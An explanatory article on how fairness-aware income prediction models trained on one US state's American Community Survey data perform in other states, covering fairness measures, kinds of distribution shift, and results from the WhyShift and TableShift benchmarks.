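# How fairness-aware models trained on one US state's census data perform in another state

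## Census data, fairness measures and the ways in which states differ

Fairness-aware machine learning is the practice of building prediction models while measuring, and often correcting, differences in how they treat groups of people, such as Black and White loan applicants. A fairness test on data from one US state describes a model's behaviour only on that state's population. Another state may have a different mix of people, different wages, and a different relationship between a person's job or schooling and their income. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) applied models trained in one state to other states and found that a model could satisfy a fairness requirement in its original state but violate it elsewhere.

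A model is trained on data from the source state and then used in the target state. A distribution shift is any difference between the model's training data and the data it is used on. The shift is spatial when the two datasets come from different places.

The experiments on this question are benchmark exercises that test methods. Researchers take survey records that already contain the right answer, withhold that answer from the model, and score the model's predictions against it. No lender or public agency acts on the predictions. Ding and colleagues similarly distinguish between comparing algorithms, which is the purpose of these datasets, and studying inequality itself, which social scientists use census records to do.

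### The survey and the income task

Each year the US Census Bureau sends the American Community Survey to about 3.5 million households. The questions cover ancestry, citizenship, education, work, language, income, disability and housing, and federal law requires people to answer. The Bureau publishes the results as tables and as microdata, which list each person's answers in a separate row. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021), a one-year file contains about two-thirds of the responses, or about 1% of the population, with about 250 variables for each person.

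To protect privacy, the Census Bureau removes names, swaps a small number of records between neighbouring areas, caps extreme values of some variables, and limits how precisely a record shows where someone lives, though it always shows the state. These measures probably have little effect on comparisons of whole states. The cap on reported income, for instance, is above $4 million, so it cannot change whether someone is recorded as earning more than $50,000. The sampling weights, however, need more care. Every record has a weight, and the Bureau tells users to apply the weights when they want figures that represent the population. A model that counts each record once learns from the unweighted sample, which may not match the population.

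Ding and colleagues released a Python package, folktables, that downloads these files and turns them into prediction tasks. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes it as free software under the MIT License. The package comes with five ready-made tasks: predicting income, public health coverage, a recent change of address, employment, and a long commute. Ding and colleagues prepared each task for the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. *ShapShift* (2026), a paper on explaining why a model's predictions change between datasets, counts 32,385 possible pairs among the 255. The package is useful here because a researcher can keep the task and the method fixed and change only the place.

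The task that matters most for comparing states is ACSIncome. The model must predict whether a person's total yearly income is above $50,000. The data include only people older than 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week in the past year and had an income above $100. The model sees ten features:

- age, sex and race
- marital status, and relationship to the household's reference person
- place of birth
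- educational attainment
- occupation, class of worker (private employee, state employee, self-employed and so on) and usual weekly hours

The ten answers do not include the state where the person lives or anything about local wages or prices. The model therefore cannot distinguish between two people with the same answers, even if one works in Boston and the other in Little Rock.

The national version for 2018 has 1,664,500 records. Always predicting "no" is correct 63.1% of the time. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reaches 77.1%. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, reach 79.7%. That is less than 17 percentage points better than always predicting "no", so a loss of five points in a new state would remove almost a third of the gain.

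ACSIncome replaced UCI Adult, an extract from a 1994 census survey that more than 300 fairness papers had used, because the old dataset's $50,000 income threshold gave a distorted picture of gaps between groups. That income was at the 76th percentile overall in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A standard model predicting who earned more than $50,000 was 85% accurate overall on the old data, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, because so few of them earned that much.

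Newer survey years are available, but future releases have become less certain. The 2024 microdata came out on 4 December 2025, according to the Census Bureau (2025). In June 2026 the Department of Commerce restricted the privacy methods that the Bureau may use, and in August the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date of the 2025 survey open while it looked for methods that comply. Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the microdata had no release date as of 13 October and that the tables appeared on 29 October. According to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a critical briefing from a data users' group, the Department's order permits only coarsening (rounding, ranges, larger categories) and suppression, which would rule out record swapping. If the Bureau merged occupations or birthplaces instead,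 an ACSIncome built from 2025 records would have slightly different features from one built from 2018 records.

Much current work still uses older survey years. An experiment in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses the 2018 survey, training on 80,000 Californians and testing on 11 other states.

### How far apart the states are

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, applied the ACSIncome filters to the 2019 records and tabulated the results for every state and Puerto Rico. The table below shows a selection of these results, with their ratio of high earners to others converted into a percentage in the last column.

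| Place | Records | White | Black | Other | Above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 7,624 | 27.44% | 1.86% | 70.70% | 42% |
| California | 197,193 | 61.41% | 4.33% | 34.26% | 44% |
| Maryland | 32,865 | 64.59% | 22.40% | 13.01% | 51% |
| Mississippi | 13,159 | 66.43% | 29.92% | 3.66% | 28% |
| Puerto Rico | 9,270 | 66.47% | 12.70% | 20.83% | 12% |
| Arkansas | 14,104 | 83.44% | 10.95% | 5.61% | 28% |
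| Montana | 5,547 | 92.03% | 0.36% | 7.61% | 32% |
| Vermont | 3,770 | 95.78% | 1.01% | 3.21% | 36% |

The White share runs from 27.44% in Hawaii to 95.78% in Vermont. The share of high earners runs from about 12% in Puerto Rico, and about 28% in Arkansas, to about 51% in Maryland, which ties with New Jersey. For the fifty states together it is about 40%. These are shares of working people in the sample, with each record counted once, so they will not match published figures for all residents. (The text of the paper gives Mississippi's Black share as 66.43%. That is the White share in its own table; the Black share is 29.92%.)

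Some of these groups are very small. Montana's 0.36% is 20 Black workers. If they earned above $50,000 as often as the state's workers in general, six or seven of them would be high earners. Any measure of how well a model recognises Black high earners in Montana would then depend on those six or seven people, so a large gap there may be noise.

The "Other" column combines seven of the survey's nine race codes, which Ghodsi and colleagues merged because each was small nationally. The group includes Asian people, Native Hawaiians, American Indians, Alaska Natives and people of two or more races, in proportions that surely differ between Hawaii and Montana. A model trained in one state may therefore apply what it learned about "Other" to a quite different mix of people in another.

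Even accuracy means different things in different states. Predicting "no" for everyone is right about 72% of the time in Arkansas and 49% in Maryland, so a model with 78% accuracy beats that baseline by about 6 percentage points in Arkansas and 29 in Maryland.

The fixed $50,000 threshold falls at about the 72nd percentile of income in Arkansas and the 49th in Maryland. The same amount also buys more in some states than in others. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Personal Consumption Expenditures by State and Real Personal Income by State* (2026) gives a 2024 price level of 110.7 for California and 86.9 for Arkansas, where 100 is the national average. At those prices, a Californian would need about $63,700 to live as well as someone in Arkansas on $50,000. Rents differ far more, with an index of 154.3 in California and 54.2 in West Virginia. The label "high earner" therefore covers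 people in rather different circumstances, depending on the state.

Where the income threshold falls also affects fairness measurements. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the 1994 data with people's actual incomes and varied the threshold from about $6,000 to about $70,000. They trained a model at each threshold and measured its accuracy and the gaps between groups, both of which changed substantially. Removing the gaps also reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000, which was close to the median income of the time, than at one near $50,000. Taking a model from Arkansas to Maryland does something similar, since the threshold stays the same but incomes differ. Part of any difference in measured fairness between two states may therefore come from where $50,000 falls in each state's income distribution. Researchers could test this by using the package to set the threshold at each state's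 median income.

### Four fairness measures from one table of counts

The fairness measures in this literature all compare groups, and they start from the same counts. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, here an income above $50,000. In an invented state with 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B earn more than $50,000, so the base rates are 50% and 20%.

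| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Earns above $50,000, model predicts yes | 40 | 16 |
| Earns above $50,000, model predicts no | 10 | 4 |
| Earns $50,000 or less, model predicts yes | 10 | 16 |
| Earns $50,000 or less, model predicts no | 40 | 64 |

The true positive rate is the share of a group's high earners whom the model correctly identifies. It is 80% in both groups (40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of a group's other members whom the model wrongly labels as high earners. It is 20% in both groups (10 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 80 in group B).

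Demographic parity holds when each group receives positive predictions at the same rate. It fails here because the model predicts "yes" for 50 people in group A and 32 in group B, a gap of 18 percentage points.

Equal opportunity holds when each group has the same true positive rate. It holds here, at 80%.

Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and also the same false positive rate in each group. It holds here too.

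Predictive parity holds when a positive prediction is right equally often in each group. In group A, 40 of the 50 positive predictions are right, which is 80%. In group B only 16 of 32 are right, which is 50%, so predictive parity fails badly. (*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) lists a related measure, for models that give a score instead of a yes or no, under the name of test fairness.)

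The same model passes two fairness tests and fails two on the same 200 people, so saying that a model "passed a fairness test" in its source state tells readers little unless they know which test.

The conflict comes from the unequal base rates. Group B has fewer high earners and more lower earners to mislabel, so when error rates are equal, a larger share of its positive predictions are wrong. Ding and colleagues cite the general result that, when base rates differ, only a perfect model can have equal error rates across groups and also be calibrated, meaning that a given score stands for the same chance of the outcome in every group. Demographic parity creates another conflict. To match group A, the model would have to predict "yes" for 50 people in group B, of whom at most 20 are high earners. At least 30 of those predictions would be wrong, raising the group's false positive rate from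 20% to at least 37.5%.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) identifies weaknesses in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. A model can reach demographic parity by giving positive predictions to random members of the disadvantaged group, regardless of their true outcomes. Equal opportunity and equalized odds avoid this by using the true outcome, but they assume that the recorded outcome is unbiased, which is a large assumption for income. If employers in a state underpay one group, the recorded incomes reflect the underpayment, and a model can satisfy equalized odds while reproducing it.

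In symbols, let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the model's prediction, with 1 for "above $50,000" and 0 otherwise. Each measure compares one probability between groups a and b:

- demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)
- equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)
- equalized odds: the same equation as for equal opportunity, and again with Y = 0
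- predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so a test allows a gap up to some tolerance. Most studies report the size of the gap, but they do not all compute it the same way. For demographic parity, Ding and colleagues subtract the Black rate of positive predictions from the White rate, so a negative number means that the model favours Black people. Ghodsi and colleagues measure how far a model departs from equalized odds by adding the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates (the share of high earners whom the model misses). Each gap lies between 0 and 1, so their sum can reach 2. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the gap is the same size for both rates. Ghodsi and colleagues compare White people with Black people and with the "Other" group separately.

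### Correcting the data, the training or the thresholds

A developer who finds a gap can try to reduce it with a fairness correction. Corrections are usually classified by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the decision thresholds.

Some methods change the data before training. One of these, reweighing, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if group and outcome were unrelated. In the table above, 70 of the 200 people are high earners. If group and income were unrelated, each group would have 35. Group B has 20, so each of its high earners receives a weight of 35/20, or 1.75. Group A has 50, so each of its high earners receives 35/50, or 0.7. After weighting, both groups have the same base rate, and an ordinary training method can be used. A more ambitious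 method, learned fair representations, replaces people's features with new ones that preserve as much of the original information as possible while meeting a fairness goal such as demographic parity.

Developers can address fairness during training by changing the training objective, which is normally to minimise prediction error. They can add a penalty that grows as the predictions become more dependent on group membership, with a weight that sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy, as the "prejudice remover" method does. Alternatively, they can impose the fairness measure as a constraint and look for the most accurate model that satisfies it.

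A developer can change the thresholds without retraining the model. Most models produce a score between 0 and 1 and predict "yes" when the score is above a threshold. If each group has its own threshold, the developer can lower group B's until 50 of its members receive a "yes", which achieves demographic parity. This takes little computation, but whoever applies the thresholds has to know each person's group.

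Ding and colleagues tested one method from each family: learned fair representations, a constrained training method, and separate thresholds. Ghodsi and colleagues combined reweighing with the prejudice remover. All of these methods take their settings from the source state's data. For example, the weight of 1.75 follows from base rates of 50% and 20%, and would be different in a state with other base rates.

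### Four ways in which two states can differ

The word "different" is too loose to predict what will happen to a model in a new state. It helps to split the data into parts. Write X for a person's recorded features other than group. The full distribution of features, groups and outcomes in a state is then a product of three factors, and there are two natural ways to write it:

P(X, A, Y) = P(A) · P(X | A) · P(Y | X, A)

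P(X, A, Y) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | Y, A)

From left to right, the factors in the first line are the size of each group, the features its members have, and how likely people with those features are to have the outcome. In the second line, each group's base rate comes before the features, which then depend on both group and outcome. A shift is a change in one or more of these factors. The table lists four kinds of shift with simplified examples, of which only the last uses real figures.

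| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, P(X) | The chance of the outcome given features and group, P(Y \| X, A) | Massachusetts has more workers with a master's degree than Arkansas, but workers with identical records are equally likely to pass $50,000 in both |
| Group base-rate shift | The base rate within groups, P(Y \| A) | The features of people with a given outcome and group, P(X \| Y, A) | Fewer people in each racial group pass $50,000 in Arkansas than in Maryland, but high earners of each group have the same spread of ages, jobs and degrees in both |
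| Conditional shift | The chance of the outcome given features and group, P(Y \| X, A) | Possibly the mix of features | A nurse with the same age, degree and hours is more likely to pass $50,000 in California than in Mississippi |
| Change in group proportions | The size of each group, P(A) | Everything within each group | Black people make up 29.92% of the records in Mississippi and 1.01% in Vermont |

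Papers name and define these shifts differently. Barrainkua and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in base rates, "concept shift" for a change in any of the conditional probabilities, and "demographic shift" for a change in group proportions. Their definition of covariate shift requires that people with the same features keep the same chance of the outcome. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), another survey, defines covariate shift only as a change in the features, and adds that the relationship between features and outcome may no longer hold. The stricter definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a state where people have different features from a state where people with the same features would earn different amounts.

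Two of the four kinds of shift, group base-rate shift and conditional shift, overlap because they come from different ways of writing the same distribution. Suppose that in some group, 60% of high earners and 20% of other people have a degree in both states, but the base rate of high earners is 50% in the source state and 20% in the target state. Out of 100 people in the source state, 30 are high earners with a degree and 10 are other people with a degree, so a person with a degree has a 75% chance of being a high earner. In the target state, the corresponding numbers are 12 and 16, and the chance drops to 43%. A group base-rate shift is therefore normally a conditional shift as well, but one with a simple structure, because within each group high earners have the same mix of features in both states, and so do other people. Some fairness measures still hold under a shift with this structure,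 and others do not.

The figures for each state do not show which kind of shift has taken place. Arkansas has 28% high earners and Maryland 51%. This difference could come from covariate shift alone, if Maryland had more people in well-paid occupations, or from lower pay for the same work in Arkansas. Telling these apart, and measuring the size of any conditional shift, requires comparing people with the same recorded features across the two states. The price figures make some conditional shift likely, because employers in cheap places can often hire for less and none of the ten features reflects local pay.

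Real pairs of states usually differ in several of these ways at once. From Maryland to Arkansas, the Black share of the records halves and the share of high earners falls by more than twenty percentage points, and the mix of occupations and the pay within each occupation probably change too. Barrainkua and colleagues say that most real-world shifts combine several kinds in this way. Methods that assume only one kind of shift are therefore likely to have trouble with these data. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026), a statistics paper, presents estimators for carrying an estimate from one state to another under stated assumptions about the shift. On the ACS income data, they did better than simpler weighting methods, especially for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee, but their confidence intervals missed the true value too often for several target states, including California, New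 York and Tennessee. The paper describes the dataset as a stress test and does not claim that its models of the shift are perfect.

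## How much accuracy is lost between states, and why

The most detailed figures on this subject come from WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models in one place and tested them in another, using three of the ready-made census tasks and two traffic datasets. They compared 22 methods and tried up to 200 settings of each for every pair of places, more than 86,000 configurations in total.

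Some of the 22 methods are ordinary models, such as logistic regression, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. Five are robust methods, which train for the worst case among populations that resemble the training data. Another six mostly reweight or discard training records to balance outcomes or groups, and the last five are fairness corrections. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 records for training and another 20,000 for choosing settings in each state that had enough.

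The three census tasks are ACSIncome, public insurance and moving house. The insurance task is to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. The moving task is to predict whether people aged 18 to 35 lived at the same address a year earlier.

XGBoost, a widely used version of gradient-boosted trees, lost 10.3 percentage points of accuracy on the income task when it went from California to Puerto Rico. It lost 16.5 points on the public insurance task between Nebraska and Louisiana, and 8.3 points on the task of predicting who moved house between Mississippi and Hawaii. Liu and colleagues picked these pairs of states to illustrate different kinds of shift, so they are not a fair sample.

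### Ordinary pairs of states

The paper's appendices give results for twelve combinations of task and source state, each tested on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The accuracies below are for LightGBM, another version of gradient-boosted trees. The counts in the last column are for XGBoost, the only method for which Liu and colleagues published them.

| Task | Source state | Accuracy at home | Average in the other 50 | Worst of the 50 | Targets losing over 5 points |
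|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | 81.8% | 77.3% | 71.1% | 14 |
| Income | Connecticut | 82.1% | 76.7% | 69.5% | 24 |
| Income | Massachusetts | 82.3% | 77.4% | 70.1% | 22 |
| Income | South Dakota | 80.2% | 76.1% | 69.6% | 9 |
| Moving house | New York | 80.6% | 74.6% | 68.7% | 31 |
| Moving house | California | 78.7% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Moving house | Mississippi | 80.0% | 72.9% | 67.9% | 34 |
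| Moving house | Pennsylvania | 78.6% | 74.7% | 69.8% | 17 |
| Public insurance | Florida | 84.6% | 77.7% | 56.9% | 29 |
| Public insurance | Texas | 86.9% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 34 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska | 86.9% | 76.6% | 52.3% | 39 |
| Public insurance | Indiana | 81.2% | 78.0% | 60.4% | 13 |

When predicting income, a model typically loses four or five percentage points of accuracy when tested in a state other than the one it was trained on. About a third of the state pairs (69 of 200) lose more than five. The loss is moderate, but five points is almost a third of the accuracy that the best national models gain over always predicting "no".

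Puerto Rico is an extreme case for a model trained in California, which loses 10.3 points there. The California model's average loss across targets is 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so its loss in Puerto Rico is almost three standard deviations above the average. Hawaii is a much more typical target for the Mississippi model, which loses 8.3 points there and 7.1 on average. The Nebraska model loses more than its average in Louisiana, but far less than the almost 35 points it loses on another target.

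(For XGBoost trained in California, the paper gives an average of 72.5% in the other states, with a standard deviation of 0.4. This is almost certainly a misprint. It would mean that practically every target lost more than eight points, when only 14 of the 50 lost more than five.)

The insurance task has the widest spread, probably partly because base rates differ between states. One robust method, trained in Indiana, evidently gave everyone the same answer, because its scores are exactly what this would produce. That answer was right for 72.2% of the Indiana records but only 43.6% in the target state where the method did worst. The most common outcome in Indiana was therefore the less common one in that state, and a model that had learned to predict it would make many mistakes there.

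The pattern is different for predicting whether young people moved house. Logistic regression averages 72.7% accuracy in the other states whichever of the four source states it was trained in, which suggests that it predicts the most common answer for nearly everyone. LightGBM trained in Mississippi averages 72.9%, so what it learned about young people there added almost nothing to its average accuracy in other states.

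The drop in accuracy from the source state can also understate how badly a model does in the target state. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, 89.4% of working people in Puerto Rico earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting that outcome would be right 89.4% of the time. The Californian XGBoost model was right about 72% of the time there, which is ten points lower than in California but nearly 18 points lower than always predicting $50,000 or less. In South Dakota, where the same prediction would be right 73.0% of the time, the Californian model was slightly less accurate.

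Liu and colleagues measure this loss with relative regret, which is how much larger the model's error is than the error of the best model for the target population. The Californian model has an error of about 28% in Puerto Rico. Always predicting "no" there has an error of 10.6%, so the Californian model's error is more than two and a half times that of the best local model. They also trained models on the largest group by sex and race in each of five common fairness datasets and tested them on the smallest. Relative regret was small in all five. In the data they examined, the relationship between features and outcomes seems to vary more between places than between these groups.

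### Splitting the loss into two parts

Covariate shift lowers accuracy when the new state has a larger share of people whose outcomes the model already predicted poorly. Conditional shift can lower accuracy even if the mix of people is the same. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a way to measure how much each shift contributes to the loss in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), and Liu and colleagues applied it to their pairs.

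The difficulty is that nobody can compare outcomes for people who live in only one of the two states. If Nebraska has no offshore oil workers, its records do not show how well a model would predict their insurance there. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on the people whom the two states have in common, in four steps:

1. Train a model in the source state and check its predictions on test records from both states.
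2. Pool the records from the two states, leave out the outcomes, and train a second model to guess which state each record comes from.
3. Weight the records by how typical they are of the other state. With equally large samples, a source record's weight is the estimated probability that a person with those features comes from the target state, and the reverse for a target record. People whose features occur in only one state get a weight close to zero.
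4. Calculate the first model's error rate on the source records as they are, on the reweighted source records, on the reweighted target records, and on the target records as they are.

After reweighting, both samples have the same mix of features, so any difference in error between them must come from conditional shift. The other two differences measure covariate shift, because they come from changing the mix of people while the outcomes within a state stay the same.

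In an invented example, the only feature is whether a person has a degree. In the source state 80% of people have one, and in the target state 20% do. In the source state, the model makes mistakes on 15% of people with a degree and 25% of people without one. In the target state, those error rates are 25% and 30%. The reweighting produces a population in which half the people have a degree.

| Records | Share with a degree | Error rate | Change from the row above |
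|---|---|---|---|
| Source state | 80% | 17% | |
| Source state, reweighted | 50% | 20% | 3 points, covariate |
| Target state, reweighted | 50% | 27.5% | 7.5 points, conditional |
| Target state | 20% | 29% | 1.5 points, covariate |

The total loss is 12 points, of which 7.5 are conditional, so the conditional share is 62.5%.

In symbols, let P be the source state and Q the target state, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates among people with features x in each. Write p(x) and q(x) for how common those features are in the two states. The shared population S has a density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are large. The loss is then a sum of three terms:

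E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle term is the conditional part. The shared population can be defined in other ways, but Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on the choice. They also warn that the division between the two covariate terms is somewhat arbitrary, but this does not matter here because Liu and colleagues add them together.

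For the three pairs above, Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift accounts for 89% of the loss from California to Puerto Rico (about 9.2 percentage points), 82% from Mississippi to Hawaii (about 6.8 points) and 62% from Nebraska to Louisiana (about 10.2 points). The Nebraska model therefore also lost about six points to covariate shift, more than the average total loss on the income task.

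Conditional shift usually caused most of the loss in ordinary pairs too. Among the pairs that lost more than five points, it caused over half the loss in 67 of 69 for income, 104 of 115 for public insurance and 84 of 99 for moving house. The clearest exception is the Californian model for moving house, where it caused over half the loss in only 9 of 17 pairs. Conditional shift mattered less for changes over time within a state. An insurance model trained on New York's 2010 records lost 6.4 points on the state's 2017 records, and conditional shift caused only 13% of that loss.

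The paper gives conflicting figures for how often conditional shift is the main cause of a loss of more than eight points. The introduction gives 80% of 169 pairs, while the main text gives 87.2%. The second figure is more reliable because an appendix repeats it and explains the calculation. The appendix also shows that 169 is the number of all pairs in the seven selected settings, including those with small losses. The paper does not state how many pairs lost more than eight points, but its percentages would fit 41 out of 47.

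These shares measure how much conditional shift affects the model's errors, not how much the relationship between features and outcomes changed. For example, if a group's outcomes differ in the new state but are easier to predict, conditional shift can reduce the error and partly cancel a loss from covariate shift. The shares also depend on the second model, which estimates from limited data how typical each person is of each state.

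The split is useful mainly because the two kinds of loss call for different remedies. Cai and colleagues discuss an employment model that was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland simply had more of the people whom the model found difficult, a developer could retrain it on West Virginia's records and give such people more weight. If Maryland had many people of a kind rare in West Virginia, the developer would need data about them. Neither remedy would help much if similar people had different chances of being employed in the two states. The developer would then need new records from Maryland with known outcomes, or additional features that explain the difference.

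### English proficiency as a missing feature

Liu and colleagues tried the last of these remedies on the move from California to Puerto Rico. To find the people most affected by conditional shift, they first trained a separate model on each place's reweighted records, then used a small decision tree to describe the people on whom the two models disagreed most. With XGBoost, these were women aged 31 or over with a college education who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

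Such jobs usually require good communication, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language affected pay. English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, but ACSIncome has no feature for language. They added each person's English proficiency from the survey and retrained the models. The accuracy loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, and all 22 methods became more accurate in Puerto Rico.

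The stated losses of 10.3 and 2.1 points do not quite match the accuracies printed next to them, which differ by 9.6 points before the change (81.4% and 71.8%) and 1.8 points after it (81.5% and 79.7%). In the July 2023 preprint of the same study, now titled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the accuracies differ by exactly 10.3 points before (81.7% and 71.4%) and 2.1 points after (81.8% and 79.7%). The published version apparently has updated accuracies but the old captions. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

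The same feature, English proficiency, made no significant difference in South Dakota, even though Wang and colleagues attributed 65% of the 9.9-point loss from California to South Dakota to conditional shift.

The example shows that conditional shift is relative to the list of features. Write C for a feature that the model does not see. The chance of a high income given the visible features is an average over the possible values of C:

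P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, C = c) · P(C = c | X), summed over the values c

Suppose people with the same X and the same C have the same chance of a high income everywhere, but C is distributed differently in the two states. Then P(Y | X) differs between the states, and a model without C faces a conditional shift. If the developer adds C, only the mix of features differs, which is a covariate shift. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is roughly what happened in Puerto Rico. They think conditional shift is so common in such tables because important features are missing, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what a model needs to name the object in it.

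The improvement may have another explanation. In California, people who speak little English tend to have lower incomes, partly because many jobs there require English. A Californian model with the new feature would therefore predict lower incomes for most of the many people in Puerto Rico who speak little English. Those predictions would usually be right, but perhaps only because incomes on the island are generally low. English proficiency would then be a marker for living in Puerto Rico, not a reason people there earn less. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Even the improved model's accuracy, 79.7%, was well below the 89.4% from always predicting "no".

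Local wages and prices are the obvious missing features for a state such as South Dakota. But a developer with data from only one state cannot add the state's price level, because it would be the same in every training record and the model could learn nothing from it. English proficiency, by contrast, was usable because it varies within California.

### Collecting a few local records

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a small amount of data from Puerto Rico would help, and whose data to collect. They trained five kinds of model on 20,000 Californian records, then added 250 Puerto Rican records, either chosen at random or taken from the group on which the Californian and Puerto Rican models disagreed most. The targeted records improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones. Targeted sets of 100, 200 and 300 records also gave a stable improvement.

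This result is promising because 250 records are little more than 1% of the training data. But Liu and colleagues call it preliminary, and they first needed records from Puerto Rico with known incomes to find the right group. They had 4,000 such records. A developer with that many could also train on all of them, so the comparison is most relevant when a small trial has revealed a problem and more data would be expensive. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that concentrating data collection on one group can raise privacy concerns.

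Local records also help in choosing between versions of a model. When Liu and colleagues selected settings by accuracy in Puerto Rico instead of California, the robust methods and the tree ensembles improved substantially. Selecting settings by how well the worst-off subgroup did in California, or by how small the gaps between subgroups were, had no significant effect.

### Smaller losses between whole regions

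*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports much smaller geographic losses. Three of TableShift's 15 tasks test a model on a region of the United States that was left out of its training data. The loss was 1.25 points for predicting whether a worker earned at least $56,000, 2.39 for whether a household with a child received food stamps, and 2.58 for whether someone voted in a presidential election. The voting figure is rather uncertain, with a standard error of 1.6 points.

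The income loss is about a quarter of the average in WhyShift, although both benchmarks use similar models. Differences in benchmark design probably explain most of the gap. A model trained on several regions learns a compromise between many local economies. A region also combines several states, so an unusual state has less effect on the result. The benchmarks also differ in their income threshold and selection of places, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much a developer would gain by adding more states to the training data.

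Geography was also among the milder shifts in TableShift. A model predicting public insurance coverage lost 14.5 points when the training and test data were split by disability status, and a model predicting pupils' answers lost 34.5 points in schools outside its training data. TableShift included only tasks with a statistically significant loss, so even these small regional losses may be larger than is typical.

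Across the 15 tasks, losses tended to be larger where the base rate changed more. This is compatible with WhyShift's emphasis on conditional shift, because a group base-rate shift is normally also a conditional shift. The reweighting method would therefore count the resulting loss mainly as conditional.

### Whether better models at home are better elsewhere

A developer with data from only one state has to choose a model by how well it does there. This often works in image recognition research, where models that do better on the original data also do better on new data, and the relationship is nearly linear. Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in TableShift. Across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, accuracy on the original population and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.81. Accuracy on the original population and the change in base rate together explained 99% of the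 variation in accuracy on the new one.

Liu and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between source and target accuracy within single pairs of places. For each pair, they fitted a line relating every configuration's accuracy in the source to its accuracy in the target. The line explained 19% of the variation in target accuracy from California to Puerto Rico, 37% from Mississippi to Hawaii, and 38% from Nebraska to Louisiana. In the two examples where covariate shift dominated, it explained 75% for New York's insurance records from 2010 to 2017 and 84% for an artificial shift from mostly younger to mostly older Californians.

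These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Gardner and colleagues pooled 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others for every model in every population, which is enough to produce a correlation. That correlation does not help a developer choose between two models for the same task, which is closer to what the WhyShift comparison measures.

Under covariate shift, the relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome being predicted is the same in both states, so a model that learned it more accurately in the source state has an advantage in both. Under conditional shift, that relationship changes, and some of what the model learned is wrong in the target state. Suppose that 60% of managers of a certain age and education earn more than $50,000 in the source state, but only 30% do in the target state. A detailed model predicts that these managers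 earn more than $50,000, which is right for 60% of them in the source state and 30% in the target state. A cruder model that predicts they don't is right for 40% in the source state and 70% in the target state.

XGBoost was more accurate than logistic regression in California (81.4% versus 80.5%) but less accurate in Puerto Rico (71.7% versus 73.2%). The most accurate method in Puerto Rico, at 73.6%, was a fairness correction that adjusts decision thresholds, although it had tied for the least accurate in California, at 77.2%. Two methods that balance the numbers of high and low earners in the training data did worst in Puerto Rico, at 64.9% and 65.9%. They probably predicted high earnings more often, which lowers accuracy where only about one person in ten is a high earner.

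In Hawaii, the five robust methods predicted whether people had moved house with about 78.5% accuracy, against 71.2% for XGBoost, though they had trailed it by three to five points in Mississippi. Their scores in Hawaii are nearly identical, so they may have done well by predicting the most common answer for almost everyone. Across all 50 targets, the same methods averaged about 72.7%, slightly below XGBoost's 73.5%.

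Choosing the model that is most accurate in the training state is still reasonable when nothing is known about the target state. Among models trained on Californian incomes, those that were clearly weaker in California were usually weaker in the other states too. The support vector machine, for example, scored 79.4% in California and averaged 74.8% elsewhere, compared with 81.8% and 77.3% for LightGBM. But a lead of less than a point in the training state barely helps predict which model will do better in a particular state. Logistic regression scored 0.7 points lower than LightGBM in California but averaged the same 77.3% elsewhere.

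No method in more recent work removes the problem. The August 2025 revision by Wang and colleagues covers 45 methods, eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations. Conditional shift was still the most common kind, and the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The underlying type of model and its settings made more difference than the details of the robust training.

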